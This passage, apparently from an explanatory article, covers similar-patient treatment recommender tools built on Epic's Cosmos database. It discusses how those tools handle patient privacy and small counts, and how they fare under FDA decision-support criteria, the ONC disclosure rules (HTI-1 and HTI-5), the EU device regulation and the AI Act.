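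Epic therefore alters the data and restricts who can see it. In the version for detailed research, software shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which was up to 30 days in 2023. Epic also removes some diagnosis codes for events that might have been in the news, such as natural disasters. An outside company reviews the risk of identification every quarter. The 2023 version left out the patient's state, but the version that Howat and colleagues describe includes it, and this makes patients with rare diseases easier to single out. Protecting patients' identities depends heavily on controlling access. About 1,080 trained users can work with individual records, but they can't export them, and Epic logs their searches.

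Everyone else sees summaries, with any count from 1 to 10 hidden. Epic also requires researchers who take results out of the database to hide any number from which a reader could work out a hidden count. If 33 of 40 patients improved, then 7 did not, so the researcher must hide the 33 as well. If Best Care Choices follows the same rule, it can show a success rate only when the treatment succeeded in at least 11 patients and failed in at least 11. That takes about 220 patients for a drug that works in 95% of them, and about 1,100 to report a side effect that affects 1%.

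For someone whose disease has 30 recorded cases, the tool may therefore have nothing to show, but rates based on so few people would be very unreliable anyway. Look-Alikes is more useful for these patients, though it carries a privacy risk. When so few people have a disease, "a nine-year-old boy in Ohio" may be enough to identify one of them, so the two doctors should share only the details needed to answer the question.

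Privacy also limits how well anyone can check the matches. Cosmos users can't trace a record back to the patient's original chart, so if a code looks wrong, they can't check it against doctors' notes, as Frankovich could with her search results.

### The FDA's test

In the United States, a tool like this may or may not be a medical device, and the answer determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device in December 2016, as the agency explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify for the exclusion, software has to meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out between them:

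- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

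Best Care Choices probably meets the first three criteria, since it works from coded records and is meant for clinicians. The fourth is harder to meet. If software recommends a lower dose because a patient's kidneys are failing, the doctor can check the blood test and look up the rule. But if it shows that 60% of similar patients did well on drug A and 52% on drug B, those figures depend on how similarity is defined, which decision point is used, how success is measured and perhaps a statistical adjustment. A doctor could review these only if the software displayed or linked to them, and few doctors could judge the adjustment during a visit.

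The criterion also concerns what the developer intends, so software that displays every detail of its method could meet it even if doctors simply take the top option, as they often did in experiments with deliberately wrong advice. It requires only that the basis for a recommendation be open to review, so a fully documented but unsound comparison, such as one between patients with mild disease on one drug and patients with severe disease on another, could also pass.

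The FDA published a new interpretation of the criteria on 6 January 2026, replacing one from 2022. Critics had complained that the older version added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency is now more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate. This change will seldom help a similar-patient recommender, which is meant to compare several reasonable treatments, but showing several options was not an obstacle under the older version either. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for one of this size.

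Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that developers who want to stay outside device regulation still have to provide clear, accessible documentation. It would make little sense for a similar-patient tool's documentation to leave out the definition of similarity. Gombar wrote in 2024 that the FDA's guidance made "patients like mine" tools medical devices, but he was referring to the 2022 version. Epic doesn't say on its Cosmos website whether it considers Best Care Choices a device.

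If the tool is not a device, the FDA doesn't review it before sale, and the supplier has no duty under device law to monitor it or report injuries. The hospital then has to do that work or require it by contract.

### Disclosure rules that end on 28 December

A different federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record software. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Under a rule called HTI-1, developers of certified software have had to give users a fact sheet, often called a model card, for each predictive tool they supply. It covers topics including the data behind the tool, how the developer tested it and whether it is fair to different groups. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks and review the information every year.

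A fact sheet for a recommender like Best Care Choices could include several details missing from Epic's website. The rule may not cover a tool that simply counts past outcomes, because it defines predictive tools as those that learn relationships from training data. A learned similarity measure would fit that definition much better than a fixed filter on age and diagnosis. Either way, the information goes to the software's users and not to the public.

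ONC is abolishing these duties. It proposed this in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the rule removes every requirement to disclose the sources behind decision support, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Both changes take effect on 28 December 2026. Developers will also no longer have to submit plans for testing certified software in real use, and will have to report results only for features that exchange data with other programs.

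ONC argues that the old requirements took developers' time away from innovation, and that buyers can ask for the information they need. After objections, it dropped many of its other proposals and removed 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still removed the requirement for fact sheets. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

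The argument that buyers can ask suppliers for this information is weak, because one supplier has 43.7% of the market and changing record software takes years. A large health system may get the information written into its contract, but a small rural hospital probably won't. Hospitals that rely on the current fact sheets should save copies this month, in case suppliers stop providing them.

National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) lists customer contracts, FDA requirements where they apply, and laws against discrimination as sources of remaining duties. Discrimination laws could matter for a tool that matches patients on demographic characteristics. Matching on race might reveal that a drug works less well in one group, or it might perpetuate years of worse treatment by presenting it as medical fact. Even the old disclosure rules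 did not require developers to show that their treatment comparisons were free of confounding.

### European device law and the AI Act

None of the four countries that contribute to Cosmos is in the European Union, but Epic has customers in 16 countries, and any company could offer a similar tool to European hospitals. The EU would treat it more strictly. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software is a device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, predict or treat disease in individual patients. The regulation has no exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review. EU guidance excludes simple searches of records, so a directory of doctors with relevant experience, like Look-Alikes, might fall outside the regulation. But the regulation would almost certainly cover a tool that compares treatments for the patient in front of the doctor.

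The regulation sorts devices by risk. Software that informs treatment decisions is in at least class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A blood pressure recommender might be in class IIa or IIb, and one that chooses cancer drugs could be in class III. In all these classes, an independent body must assess the product before sale. The maker needs clinical evidence that the software works as claimed, must collect data on its performance after sale, and must report serious incidents to the authorities.

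The evidence a company needs therefore depends on how it words its claim. A company that promises to show "what's worked best" needs evidence of that, whereas one that promises only to display past outcomes needs less. The regulation doesn't specify how to compare treatments fairly, and it doesn't generally require a randomised trial of software, so much depends on how well the assessor understands confounding. The regulation also partly exempts hospitals that build devices for their own patients, if no equivalent product on the market meets the need. Under this exemption, a European hospital that built its own recommender could avoid the outside assessment but would still have to meet the basic safety requirements.

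The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device and needs an independent assessment. A learned similarity measure would normally count as AI. A tool that only filters records and counts outcomes might not, even though it can mislead a doctor just as badly. The main duties would apply to a similar-patient recommender as follows:

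| Duty | What it would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records that represent the intended patients well enough, suit the place of use and have been checked for bias | Whether similar patients actually received each treatment |
| Information for users | Instructions that give the tool's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance in particular groups | Whether the doctor sees patient numbers and margins of error on the screen |
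| Human oversight | Trained staff who understand the tool's limits, know about automation bias and can reject the advice | How to show that the oversight works |
| Logs and monitoring | Automatic logs, which the hospital keeps for at least six months, and a supplier's plan for tracking performance | How to tell whether patients would have done better on another drug |

The data requirement would be a serious obstacle to using Cosmos in Spain, for example. The developer would have to show that comparisons based mostly on Americans hold for Spanish patients, who may take different drugs and see doctors under different conditions. Even perfectly representative records are useless for comparing treatments without overlap, meaning that similar patients received each treatment.

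Six months of logs is also too little for a blood pressure tool whose outcomes can take a year to appear. That is the Act's minimum, and hospitals are expected to keep logs for as long as the system's purpose requires, so a hospital could reasonably keep them for several years. The oversight duty is unusual because it explicitly mentions automation bias, but being aware of the bias may not be enough, since wrong advice has misled even doctors trained in AI.

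None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Act as passed set 2 August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later, the Commission also proposed that most of the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices. Until the duties take effect, European hospitals must rely mainly on the device regulation, which requires clinical evidence and monitoring but covers in much less detail whose records a tool learned from.
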